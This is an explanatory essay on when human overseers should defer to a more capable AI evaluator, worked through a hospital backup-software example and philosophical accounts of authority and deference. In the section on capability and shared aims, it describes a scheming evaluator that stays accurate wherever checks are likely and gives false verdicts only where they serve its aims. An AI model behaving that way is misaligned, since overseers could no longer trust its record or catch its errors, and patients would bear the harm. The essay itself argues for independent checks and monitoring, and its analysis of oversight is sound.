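# When human overseers should defer to a more capable AI model's judgment

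## What it means for an overseer to defer to a model

Deferring to an AI model means accepting its judgment because it is the model's, without having confirmed oneself that it is correct. Anyone who supervises AI systems that have better judgment than they do on at least some questions has to decide when to defer. Suppose a software engineer at a hospital approves changes to the program that backs up patient records. An AI agent has written a change, and a second model has reviewed it and rated it safe. The engineer reads the same code and thinks it is unsafe, because the program would delete the old backup before confirming that the new one is readable. Of the last 100 changes whose effects later became clear, the reviewing model had judged 95 correctly and the engineer 85.

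The engineer here is an overseer, a person responsible for checking, approving or correcting what an AI system does. The reviewing model is an AI evaluator, a model that judges an AI system's work or conduct or advises the overseer on it. Using an AI evaluator is one form of scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors on the task. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap in capability widens, especially when a system works at machine scale and speed. For sufficiently powerful systems, they therefore plan to use AI in the oversight itself rather than rely on people alone. The engineer then has to worry about both the model that wrote the change and the model that approved it.

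When the two disagreed, the evaluator was right more often. It made 5 errors and the engineer made 15. If they never misjudged the same change, they disagreed 20 times and the evaluator was right in 15 of those cases. If the engineer also misjudged every change that the evaluator did, they disagreed 10 times and the evaluator was right each time. On this record alone, the evaluator has between a 75% and a 100% chance of being right about the backup program. The engineer has good reason to reconsider, but may still have a one in four chance of having spotted a fault that could destroy patient records.

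### Believing, acting, delegating and checking

"Trusting the model" could mean several things for this engineer, and evidence in favour of one of them is often weak evidence for another.

The engineer could believe the verdict that the change is safe, or could act on it by approving the change. Either can happen without the other. Someone who is 90% sure that the change is safe can still refuse to approve it, since a day's delay does little harm and losing records does a great deal. If losing the records would be a hundred times as bad as the delay, approval makes sense only when the chance of a fault is below about 1%, and a record of 95 in 100 is not enough to show that it is. An employee, on the other hand, may carry out an instruction they believe is mistaken because the person who gave it has practical authority, which is philosophers' term for the standing to give directives that others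 ought to follow. A person or system has epistemic authority when it is so much better placed to judge a question that its view gives others special reason to believe it. An evaluator could have a good deal of epistemic authority about backup software and no practical authority over the hospital's staff.

Delegation goes further than either. For example, the hospital could adopt a rule that every change the evaluator rates as safe goes live without human review. An engineer who defers on one task still looks at the case and may notice something odd. A standing rule commits the hospital in advance to verdicts on changes that nobody has written yet, some of which will differ from anything in the record. At 95% accuracy, the evaluator would misjudge about fifty of every thousand changes, and nobody would review the ones it wrongly passed. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also warns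 that specialists who consistently defer may lose the competence they would need to challenge the system. Delegation can still be justified, because reviewing every change takes time that the engineer could spend on the risky ones, and a rule can do well overall while going wrong in particular cases. But the hospital needs evidence about the whole class of decisions before adopting such a rule, and an accurate verdict on Tuesday's change provides very little.

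Sometimes the engineer can check a model's answer directly, and accepting it after that is not deference. If a model gives two factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to see whether the answer is right, without trusting the model. The engineer could likewise run the new program on a spare machine, restore the backup and see whether the records open. Most checks cover only part of a question, though. The restored backup may open on the spare machine but fail under the load of a working hospital, and the engineer must still choose between two judgments on the part that the check didn't cover.

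### Two answers and three conditions

Philosophers who write about epistemic authority give two main answers about what the engineer should believe. One is preemptive deference, in which the authority's judgment replaces one's own reasons on the question. The engineer would set aside the worry about deleted backups and believe what the evaluator's verdict implies. The rationale is that mixing in a less reliable judgment tends to lower accuracy.

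The other answer is total-evidence weighing, which treats the authority's judgment as one strong reason to combine with one's own. The overseer still considers the worry about deleted backups, although the evaluator's better record may outweigh it. Lange prefers this view for AI, partly because an overseer who has discarded every independent reason cannot easily tell when the system fails.

The two answers differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. In Lange's version, the user still defers by default, and holds back or reconsiders only when there is a defeater, which is evidence that cancels or weakens the reason to trust a judgment. Lange lists four: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The hospital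 case depends on the fourth. If the evaluator took the order of deletion into account and found a safeguard elsewhere in the code, its verdict already accounts for the engineer's objection. If the evaluator did not consider the order, the objection is new evidence, and the engineer has much less reason to trust the verdict. The engineer cannot tell which happened from a rating of "safe" alone.

Deference is more reasonable when a system has demonstrated its reliability, is transparent about its limitations, and suits the domain. Lange names a version of each condition.

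A track record is the most obvious thing to ask for, but it is easy to read too much into one. The 95 correct verdicts are evidence only because something other than the evaluator's own opinion established the truth about those changes. They also mix two kinds of disagreement. An evaluator might be nearly always right when it flags a fault that the engineer missed, but right only half the time when it passes a change that the engineer would have stopped. The engineer needs the second figure, which an overall score hides. A record can also go out of date, since a developer may replace the model behind the evaluator with a new version that has no record.

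Transparency can mean that an overseer sees how the model reached its verdict, what reasons it gives, or how confident it is. The reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the verdict. Stated confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that verdicts given at 90% confidence are correct nine times in ten. An engineer with a calibrated evaluator could tell a confident "safe" from a doubtful one without following any of the reasoning.

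Domain is the kind of question being asked. An evaluator with an excellent record on web applications may have no record on backup software, so the engineer has to judge whether its skill carries over. The hospital will eventually find out whether the backup restores correctly, but some questions have no answer that anyone can look up later. For example, whether the hospital should accept a small risk of data loss for a cheaper system depends partly on what it values, so it is hard even to define a record of correct verdicts on such questions.

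### How far models have moved ahead

Overseers have had to take these questions more seriously because of results like the one Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) on October 22, 2026, alongside a paper in *Science*. The system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, works through a case in steps, whereas most medical AI takes in a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans all at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, reviews the results and orders more if needed, revising its working hypotheses throughout. A simulated panel of clinical experts does the reasoning.

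The researchers tested the system in simulation on 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and it reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The gap was narrower on a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, where the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

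Based on these numbers, a general physician who disagrees with this system about a similar case should think the system is more likely to be right. That conclusion is about what to believe, and the study gives much less support to a hospital that wants to hand diagnosis over to the system. The study compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and simulated cases cannot show how treatment would have gone. The system also missed the diagnosis in about 50 of the 304 cases, and it matters a great deal to an overseer how many of those a physician would have caught. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

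Software shows the same trend on a different scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by their time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In METR's original plot, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with tasks that would take people far longer. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Longer tasks are a problem for oversight. If a model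 completes work that would take a skilled person three days, an overseer would have to spend three days to check it by redoing it.

The horizon is a poor guide to how far anyone should trust a particular result, since it is defined as the task length at which the model fails half the time. An engineer who wants to be right 99 times in 100 would have to look at much shorter tasks. Any one model's horizon is also a rough estimate, less well established than the speed of the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning a horizon of 10 hours into about 4 or about 23. Fithian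 also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR's newer tasks also include some that call for judgment, and models did worse on these. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance, as Newsroom America reported. This is partly because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, works best where a computer can check success automatically, as in coding and mathematics. Models have improved most on work that someone can check afterwards, where overseers have least need to defer. Overseers most want advice on questions that no test will settle. Diagnosis falls between these cases because a right answer exists, but the physician does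 not yet have it.

### Capability and shared aims

A diagnosis score or a time horizon measures what a model can do, not whether it shares its overseer's aims. A very capable evaluator with different aims could be a worse adviser than a mediocre one.

Shah and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI system can cause harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does not know that it will cause harm. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system causes harm knowingly, for instance by confidently giving answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. They use "know" broadly enough to include a bias that training has instilled as a kind of instinct, so misalignment in their sense need not involve any attempt to deceive.

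Shah and colleagues list greater capability as one of the remedies for mistakes. It is not a comparable remedy for misalignment, and may make misalignment harder to detect, because a more capable system is better able to produce a wrong answer that looks right. The definition of epistemic authority that Lange takes from the philosopher Christoph Jäger allows for this difference, because it requires an authority to be both able and prepared to help others reach their goals in the domain. High scores are evidence that a system is able to help, but showing that it is prepared to help takes separate evidence.

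The most worrying possibility is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its overseers do not share. Scheming would make the track record weaker evidence. An evaluator that makes honest mistakes will tend to make them whether or not people check, so a sample of its verdicts is evidence about the rest. A scheming evaluator could be accurate wherever a check was likely and give false verdicts only where they served its aims. Its record of 95 correct verdicts out of 100 would look the same as an honest evaluator's. Delegation makes this worse because, under a standing rule, the evaluator makes many more decisions and people check fewer of them.

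Shah and colleagues do not assume that training will remove the problem. As a second line of defence, they treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working for someone else, and use monitoring and access restrictions to limit the harm it could do. The hospital's engineer can do something similar on a small scale by restoring the backup on a spare machine. Unlike another hundred correct verdicts from the evaluator, that test would expose an unreadable backup, whether the evaluator had missed the fault or passed it on purpose.

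## Arguments about action: when anyone has a claim to be followed

A hospital that changes its software daily does not have time to restore a backup on a spare machine for every change, so someone will eventually have to act on a verdict that nobody has tested. Philosophers who study when one person ought to act on another's judgment have mostly considered courts, employers and governments. The account they discuss most is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz starts from whether following someone helps people do what they already have reason to do, so his account is easy to apply to an adviser with no rank or office.

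### Raz's arbitrator

Raz explains the account with two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. Suppose they are neighbours who disagree about who should pay for a broken fence. The arbitrator should decide by the considerations that already apply to the neighbours, such as who broke the fence and what they had agreed about repairs. Raz calls this the dependence thesis. An arbitrator who favoured whichever neighbour was more likely to bring them more business would violate it, even if the ruling happened to be fair.

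Under the normal justification thesis, a person normally has authority over others if they would probably act better on the reasons that apply to them by treating that person's directives as binding than by following those reasons directly. The neighbours can have reason to accept the ruling even if the arbitrator knows no more than they do, because each of them has a stake in the answer and the arbitrator has none. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, gives the similar case of a sick doctor who does better by following a slightly less expert colleague, because emotional involvement biases the doctor's own judgment.

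Under the preemption thesis, the ruling then replaces the reasons that the arbitrator was there to assess. A neighbour ordered to pay half cannot refuse on the ground that a third would be fairer, because the arbitrator has settled that question. The neighbour may still think a third would be fairer, but may not act on that belief. Weighing the old reasons alongside the ruling would count them twice. Raz also argues that people who keep second-guessing a better judge lose some of the benefit. Linda Zagzebski later applied this argument to belief.

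An evaluator's aims matter to the dependence thesis. If a developer trained the evaluator to give verdicts that customers like, those verdicts are not based on the patients' interests, and the evaluator will keep performing well only while the verdicts that please customers also protect records.

The normal justification thesis also gives the hospital's engineer a different test from accuracy. Suppose that over 1,000 changes the evaluator makes 50 errors, passing 20 faulty changes and stopping 30 sound ones. The engineer makes 150 errors, but passes only 5 faulty changes and stops 145 sound ones. If passing a faulty change is a hundred times as bad as delaying a sound one, the evaluator's errors do as much harm as 2,030 delays, and the engineer's as much as 645. So the engineer protects patients better despite making three times as many errors. On these numbers, the evaluator has no authority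 over the engineer when it passes a change, but it might have some when it stops one, because obeying a mistaken stop only delays a sound change.

### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Even a good arbitrator sometimes gets a case wrong, and Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. His example is adding up about thirty numbers. If exactly one has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. Another total may be wrong by thousands, and nobody would notice without redoing the sum.

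If a ruling lost its force whenever it contained a great mistake, the neighbours would have to go through the whole case again to check for one, and the arbitrator would have saved them no work. An exception for clear mistakes avoids this problem, because people can see a clear mistake without repeating the reasoning. Raz does not commit himself to the exception, but argues that authority could still serve its purpose with it in place.

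An evaluator has made a clear mistake if it reviewed yesterday's version of the program, or if its report describes a safeguard in a file that doesn't exist. The engineer's worry about the order of deletion is less clear than it looks, because the code may have a safeguard elsewhere. A more capable judge will sometimes be right in ways that look like blunders to a weaker one. The decimal fraction is a good example of the kind of error an overseer can rely on, because no extra knowledge could make that total correct.

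The overseer can still guard against some of the worst errors. Only a second review would show whether the evaluator has made a great mistake, but the engineer knows in advance that any mistake about deleting the sole copy of patient records would be a great one. The hospital can therefore withhold such decisions from the evaluator, for instance by requiring a test restore before any change that deletes data. This is compatible with Raz's account, because a directive replaces only the reasons within the authority's jurisdiction, and the hospital can define the evaluator's jurisdiction narrowly.

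### Two limits

Twenty years later, Raz modified parts of the account and defended it against critics in *The Problem of Authority*. The revised account has two limits that matter a great deal for AI.

On some matters, it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. Raz's earlier examples were choosing a career and friends. A government might pick better careers for some citizens than they would pick themselves, but it would still have no right to do so. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, traces this limit to the value Raz places on autonomy. People partly create their own lives by choosing projects and relationships, so making these choices themselves is part of what they have reason to want.

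The engineer gains little from personally deciding the order in which a program deletes files, but patients lose a great deal if someone else decides for them whether a longer life is worth a painful treatment. So a physician may have good reason to accept a diagnosis from a system like Microsoft's, but much less reason to let it choose the treatment. This limit on deference protects the person whose life is at stake, who is usually not the overseer.

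The other limit is that people must be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Raz argues that they can reliably follow a legitimate authority only if they have reliable beliefs about who has legitimate authority. He requires only as much inquiry as the importance of the matter warrants. Even a very accurate evaluator would probably fail this condition if the developer kept its test results secret. If the evaluator might be scheming, the engineer cannot get the knowledge Raz requires from its record alone.

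Kirby finds a weakness in the argument for this limit. People can reliably conform to good directives without believing anything about the source, for example because they fear punishment. A hospital could get the same effect with a lock that keeps every change offline until the evaluator approves it. Kirby therefore reads the limit as protecting something besides good results, namely people's ability to use an authority by judging for themselves whom to follow.

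It is unclear whether people must believe that an authority qualifies before it binds them, or whether it is enough that they could find out. Requiring belief lets an employee who stubbornly distrusts the evaluator escape its authority. Without that requirement, the employee may have a duty to obey a source they judge they should ignore. Kirby argues that Raz needs the belief requirement to preserve self-reliance but has to drop it to support his view of government. A hospital that wants its rule to bind sceptical staff would do better to rely on their employment contracts than on the evaluator's record.

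### Being right and being in charge

Raz's critics can accept that people with good judgment should be listened to but deny that they have a claim to be obeyed. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, holds that the normal justification thesis gives the wrong kind of reasons, because someone does not become an authority just because people would benefit from treating them as one.

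*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) quotes at length Darwall's main example, a financial expert. Someone saving for retirement would do better to follow the expert's directions than to choose investments alone. The saver might be foolish to ignore her, but she has no right to be obeyed. For Darwall, authority requires the standing to hold others accountable, and that standing comes from relationships in which people can make claims on one another, not from knowing more about investments.

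In *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, Raz (2010) agreed that the expert has no authority over the saver, but denied that she meets the normal justification thesis. Once she has named the best fund and the saver believes her, she no longer knows better than the saver which fund to choose, so treating her words as an order would add nothing.

This reply has the awkward consequence that the expert gains authority over a saver who refuses to believe her, since the saver still knows less than she does, but lacks that authority over a sensible client. McBride also points out that, on the principles behind the reply, the normal justification thesis would need some addition even to class the expert as an epistemic authority, which she plainly is.

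Raz makes the stronger point that expertise matters to practical authority only in combination with something else, such as a need for coordination. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, builds a partial defence of expert authority on a similar idea, using David Enoch's distinction between pointing out a reason and triggering one. A friend who mentions that it is your grandmother's birthday points out a reason you already had to call her. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing triggers a reason for the driver to stop, because the driver already had reason to stop if someone crossed. The financial expert only points out reasons. An official who tells everyone to drive on the left triggers a reason to do so, because each driver already had reason to do what the others do.

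Most of an evaluator's verdicts resemble the financial expert's advice. A rating of "safe" gives the engineer information about a program but doesn't direct anyone to do anything, and practical authority, as Raz describes it, requires directives. McMyler (2014) observes in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* that someone who copies a neighbour's gardening techniques is not obeying the neighbour, because the neighbour has given no instructions.

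The hospital can turn a model's output into something like a directive. Suppose it announces that three departments will switch to a new backup format at whatever hour the model picks. If the model picks 2 a.m., every department has a reason to switch then, because one that switched alone would lose access to the others' files. Many other hours would have worked just as well, so the duty to switch at 2 a.m. comes much more from the hospital's announcement than from the model's superior judgment.

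In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) asks the person who knows best, "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Peter notes that someone who rejects this inference can still think that authority requires expertise, or can think that expertise is the wrong basis for authority. Raz's reply to Darwall fits the first position, and Darwall holds the second.

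Peter accepts neither view. She argues against Darwall that people can hold themselves accountable to the truth about what they ought to do, so knowledge of that truth can help ground a duty. But people can reasonably contest anyone's claim to expertise on abortion, climate change and many other political questions. They still need binding decisions, which they can get by agreeing on a procedure or an arbitrator and holding one another to the result. Her argument gives an accurate evaluator a better claim to be followed on technical questions than Darwall would allow, provided its verdict triggers a reason to comply.

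Being allowed to enforce a decision is also different from being able to create a duty. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, describes a state as legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands, and as having authority if those commands can create duties. A hospital may be entitled to block system changes that the evaluator has rejected, but it doesn't follow that an engineer who thinks the evaluator is wrong has a duty to keep quiet.

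### Whether the procedure matters

Hershovitz objects that Raz's normal justification thesis leaves out how an authority reaches its decisions. A patient has little reason to care whether a doctor reads the medical literature or asks a specialist, as long as the treatment is right. People do care how governments decide. A government that made excellent laws in secret would still disrespect its citizens, because they would have no part in decisions that shape their lives. Hershovitz concludes that the thesis cannot be the main test of political authority, and that deciding together can matter more than reaching the right decision. He adds that a fair procedure could lose its claim to be followed if it kept producing disasters.

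A defender of Raz might answer that citizens have reason to respect fair procedures, so obeying a democratic law is one way of acting on their reasons. Hershovitz rejects this defence because it would make the normal justification thesis agree with every true theory of legitimacy and rule nothing out. The test for a directive about prescription drugs should be whether people who follow it make better decisions about drugs.

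Raz concedes that participation is valuable in itself and can justify some loss in the quality of decisions, though he holds that a democracy's legitimacy depends on its ability to make sound ones. Hershovitz would tolerate a larger loss.

A hospital makes both kinds of decision. It can leave a technical question, such as whether a backup will restore, to whoever judges best. Deciding which patients go first when there are too few beds is closer to making law, because people disagree about what is fair and some of them will lose. A model that predicted survival perfectly would settle only part of this question, and patients who lost their place would still have a complaint if the hospital had adopted the model's ranking without consulting anyone.

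### Deciding on behalf of other people

Raz's arbitrator gives a ruling to the people who must live with it. Here the engineer, as overseer, follows the evaluator, but the patients bear the consequences. The patients receive no directive and may not know that the evaluator exists. Even a conclusive argument that the engineer should follow the evaluator would not show that the evaluator has authority over the patients.

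Authority in Raz's sense also varies from person to person. Hershovitz points out that a doctor can be an authority for a patient who knows no medicine but not for a patient who is a better doctor. An evaluator could be an authority for a newly hired engineer but not for the specialist who designed the backup system. A diagnostic model could be right about most patients and unreliable for those with a rare condition. An overseer who adopts one rule for everyone will impose it on some people who would do better without it. That may be worth accepting, since a separate rule for each person would be unworkable, but the average record does not justify the rule to those people.

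An overseer can commit an organisation to a model's verdict only within the powers that the organisation has given them. The engineer has the power to approve software changes and may rely on the evaluator when doing so. If the engineer has no power to decide that patients should accept a higher risk of losing their records, they cannot pass that decision to a model either.

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* starts from the people affected by decisions. He defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of others who cannot do the same in return, which covers patients who never obey anybody. One of his examples is COMPAS, a secret algorithm that informs US decisions about whom to detain before trial. The company's chief executive could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to use a different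 understanding of fairness. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through the courts or legislatures.

Lazar argues that people who hold such power need more than good aims. They must keep within defined limits, apply public rules consistently, let people see and answer the reasons for an adverse decision, and face removal if they fail. They also need a right to hold the power, which Lazar bases on authorisation by the people subject to it. Like Estlund, he rejects the view that competence alone confers this right.

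Raz gives authorisation much less weight, since he thinks consent generally cannot legitimise an authority that fails an independent test. His view is a useful warning to hospitals that rely on consent forms, because a patient's signature does not make an inaccurate diagnostic system safer to follow. But if a patient has refused to let an AI system decide, Lazar's view explains why the system's accuracy doesn't entitle the hospital to go ahead anyway.

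The duty to explain follows from Lazar's other standards. He imagines a state that uses its power for good ends but prevents citizens from finding out whether it uses that power properly. The citizens could not hold the state to account, and Lazar adds that they would not be its equals, because people who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals do not have equal relations with them. Those who authorise power must therefore be able to find out whether its holders use it properly, and the holders must be able to explain their decisions and the computational tools behind them. They owe this explanation to the whole political community as well as to the individuals a decision affects.

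How much an overseer must explain depends on who is asking and why. A hospital board deciding whether the engineer may rely on the evaluator needs to know the evaluator's error rates on backup software, which changes it may approve and who can overrule it. The engineer can provide this without understanding how the evaluator works internally. A patient whom a model has ranked low for a bed needs a fuller explanation, because nobody can contest a ranking without knowing what it was based on. If the hospital cannot find out, it has a reason to treat the ranking as advice, even if the model predicts better than hospital staff.

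Insisting on explanations can harm the people they are supposed to protect. If an unexplained system diagnosed many more patients correctly, refusing to use it would leave more of them misdiagnosed. Lazar allows that a sufficiently important end can sometimes override his standards. That may cover such a case, but it gives an overseer little help in deciding how large the benefit must be.

Overseers can reduce the risk by keeping the power to withdraw a rule. This limits how long a bad rule lasts and lets a hospital reconsider when a developer replaces the model. But it doesn't bring back lost records, and it helps only if someone would notice that the rule was failing. A hospital that never reviewed the changes its evaluator passed might discover a fault only when it needed the backup. To make revocation useful, the hospital would have to test a sample of those changes and give someone the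 authority to suspend the rule.

The engineer remains accountable throughout. Peter argues that people can be accountable for what they believe as well as for what they do, and can deserve blame for believing something that readily available evidence contradicts. "The model rated it safe" is a good defence if the engineer knew the evaluator's record on similar changes, stayed within the hospital's rule and had no sign of a clear mistake, but a poor one if the evaluator's report named the wrong file and the engineer approved the change without reading it.

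## Arguments about belief: replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Raz's arbitrator decides what the neighbours should do, but they may keep their own opinions. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account to opinions. On her view, an engineer who recognises the evaluator as the better judge of backup software should approve the program it passed and also stop believing that the program is unsafe.

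### Zagzebski's theses

Zagzebski's preemption thesis, as restated in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), is that when I treat someone as an epistemic authority, the fact that they believe something is a reason for me to believe it too, and that reason replaces my other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. The replaced reasons do not disappear. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver is still in a hurry and knows it, but the hurry has no bearing on whether to stop.

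Zagzebski's two justification theses set out when someone deserves this treatment. Under the first, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what they believe than by working out the answer myself. The second changes the aim to forming a belief that will survive my own conscientious reflection. Zagzebski defines being conscientious as using one's faculties as well as one can to get at the truth. She also counts satellite navigation systems as authorities, though she agrees with McMyler that trust between people gives human authority something these systems lack.

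Lackey objects that the second thesis is too easy to satisfy. Someone who grew up among white supremacists will probably still accept the group's teachings on reflection, because the beliefs they reflect with came from the group. An overseer could have a milder form of this problem. If the engineer had learned to review code by reading the evaluator's reviews, its verdicts would seem right on reflection even if they were wrong. The first thesis is safer here, provided that the engineer judges the evaluator by something independent of it, such as whether backups restore.

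The first thesis has a different weakness, which Keren illustrates with two students in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. Al is very likely to get a certain question wrong by himself, and only slightly less likely to get it wrong if he copies Sue. Copying Sue is his best way of reaching an answer, but he shouldn't believe that answer, because the fact that his own guess would have been worse doesn't justify believing it.

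Zagzebski accepts that her thesis needs a qualification for such cases, and Keren suggests one: the believer must have good grounds to think that the authority has good reasons. The condition is needed because an epistemic authority can only pass on good reasons that it already has. Declaring a program safe doesn't create a good reason to think it is safe, whereas an order to drive on the left can create a reason to do so. The evaluator's record of 95 correct verdicts to the engineer's 85 is evidence both that it is better than the engineer and that it is reliable. A record of 55 to 45 would be evidence only that it is better.

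### The track-record argument

Zagzebski's main argument for preemption comes from Raz, whose example was someone deciding whether to sell shares on an expert's advice. Suppose the engineer wants to give the evaluator a lot of credit without giving up their own judgment. For each change, the engineer first reaches a verdict alone and then adds some weight to the evaluator's side. When the two disagree, the engineer switches to the evaluator's verdict only if the engineer's own reasons are weak enough for the added weight to exceed them.

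On changes where the engineer adopts the evaluator's verdict, the engineer's error rate will now match the evaluator's, but where the engineer holds out, it will stay at its previous, higher level. Holding out therefore worsens the engineer's overall record, and the engineer can match the evaluator only by always adopting its verdict.

At the hospital, if the engineer and the evaluator never misjudge the same change, they disagree on 200 of 1,000 changes, and the evaluator is right in 150 of those cases. An engineer who always adopts the evaluator's verdict makes 50 errors. An engineer who keeps their own verdict in 40 typical disagreements is wrong in 30 of them and adopts 40 wrong verdicts from the evaluator in the other 160, for a total of 70 errors.

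Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats did better than people at predicting whether a light would flash green or red. When the light was green 75% of the time, the rats always chose green and were right 75% of the time. People chose green only 75% of the time, which would make them right about 62.5% of the time. She concludes that once we have identified an expert, we should follow their advice every time.

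Lackey replies that this would support always following the expert, but not setting one's own reasons aside. The engineer could keep weighing the worry about deleted backups, give the evaluator's verdict enough weight to always override that worry, and still make the same 50 errors.

In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel answers that this works for yes-or-no beliefs but not for degrees of confidence. If the evaluator is 90% confident that the program is safe, and the engineer gives any weight to their own worry, the engineer will end up slightly less than 90% confident. That difference is an error if the evaluator has already accounted for the worry, but may be an improvement if it hasn't.

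### Holding out against a better judge

The argument depends on Raz's assumption that there is "no other relevant information available", so the engineer's judgment is no better than usual in the cases where the engineer does not defer. Keren and Lackey each describe a policy that might work better than complete deference.

Keren's policy uses the option of suspending judgment, which people have with beliefs but not with shares. Someone who cannot decide whether the program is safe can suspend judgment, which gives up the chance of a true belief but avoids a false one, whereas someone who cannot decide whether to sell shares keeps them, just as if they had decided not to sell. If the engineer suspended judgment in all 200 disagreements, they would have no false beliefs left, because both judges are right about the other 800 changes. But they would give up the 150 true beliefs that the evaluator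 could have supplied, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is more than three times as bad as a true one is good.

This result depends heavily on the engineer and the evaluator never making the same mistake. If the engineer misjudges every change that the evaluator does, they disagree 100 times and the evaluator is right each time. Suspending judgment then loses 100 true beliefs and prevents no false ones.

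Zagzebski replies to Keren that an authority can suspend judgment too. She argues that the engineer's record will still be better if the engineer believes when the evaluator believes and suspends judgment when the evaluator does. This doesn't fully answer Keren, because the evaluator may not know that a second reviewer has independently reached the opposite verdict, in which case only the engineer has that evidence.

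Lackey's policy is to follow the authority except when one is certain it is wrong. She also offers two variants, one with an exception for when one knows the authority is wrong and the other for when one finds its claim highly doubtful. She thinks people who adopted any of these policies would do better than the rats.

Defenders of deference reply that both policies assume the weaker judge can spot the stronger judge's errors. If the engineer could reliably tell which of the evaluator's verdicts were wrong, the engineer would be the better judge of those changes, and the evaluator would have no authority over them. They add that suspending judgment improves accuracy only where the evaluator does worse than a coin toss.

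Sometimes the assumption is true, though. Suppose the engineer feels certain in 20 of the 200 disagreements and overrides the evaluator only in those. If the engineer is right in 15 of the 20, total errors fall from 50 to 40. If the engineer is right in only 5, they rise to 60. Overriding helps whenever the engineer is right in more than half of the cases they override, even if they are right in only a quarter of disagreements overall. Lackey describes this as an exception to deference. It could also be described as a limit on the evaluator's authority, but the number of errors would be the same. A hospital could find out whether overriding helps by having engineers write down when they feel certain and later checking who was right.

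It should not assume that the answer will favour the engineers. Hexsel notes that when people are certain an expert is wrong, it is often because they are ignorant of the subject. Lackey's variant about knowledge avoids this problem by definition, since nobody can know something false, but learning that an expert disagrees undermines most claims to know.

A game-show puzzle that Grundmann discusses in *Preemptive Authority* shows that people can feel certain and be wrong. A car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks the first. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers a switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice still has only a one in three chance of being right. Yet studies found that about 85% of people stay with their first choice, because the two closed doors seem equally likely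 to hide the car. People who override mathematicians whenever they feel certain would make the same mistake.

### The doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour

Some expert advice is so absurd that following it would be less reasonable than overriding it. In Zagzebski's example, a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, more than one every second, for the rest of their life. If the physician's judgment replaces all the patient's own reasons about the dose, the patient seems to have no grounds for refusing.

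Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority, because people trust their belief that they shouldn't take so many pills more than they trust their judgment that this physician is a good guide to their health. Lackey objects that a patient who kept trusting the physician would still, on Zagzebski's view, have reason to take the pills. And people find advice absurd only when they compare it with everything else they know, which looks very much like the weighing that preemption is supposed to rule out.

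A better version of Zagzebski's answer treats the duty to defer as conditional. Reason requires that if the patient judges the physician to be superior on this question, the patient defers. The patient can comply either by deferring or by withdrawing that judgment, and can still use their own beliefs about pills to decide which to do.

To choose between them, the patient can compare two probabilities. Suppose that before the appointment the patient thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that the physician was not the better judge of medical questions, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that anyone should take 4,000 pills an hour. The first is 10,000 times as likely as the second, so the patient should withdraw trust in the physician.

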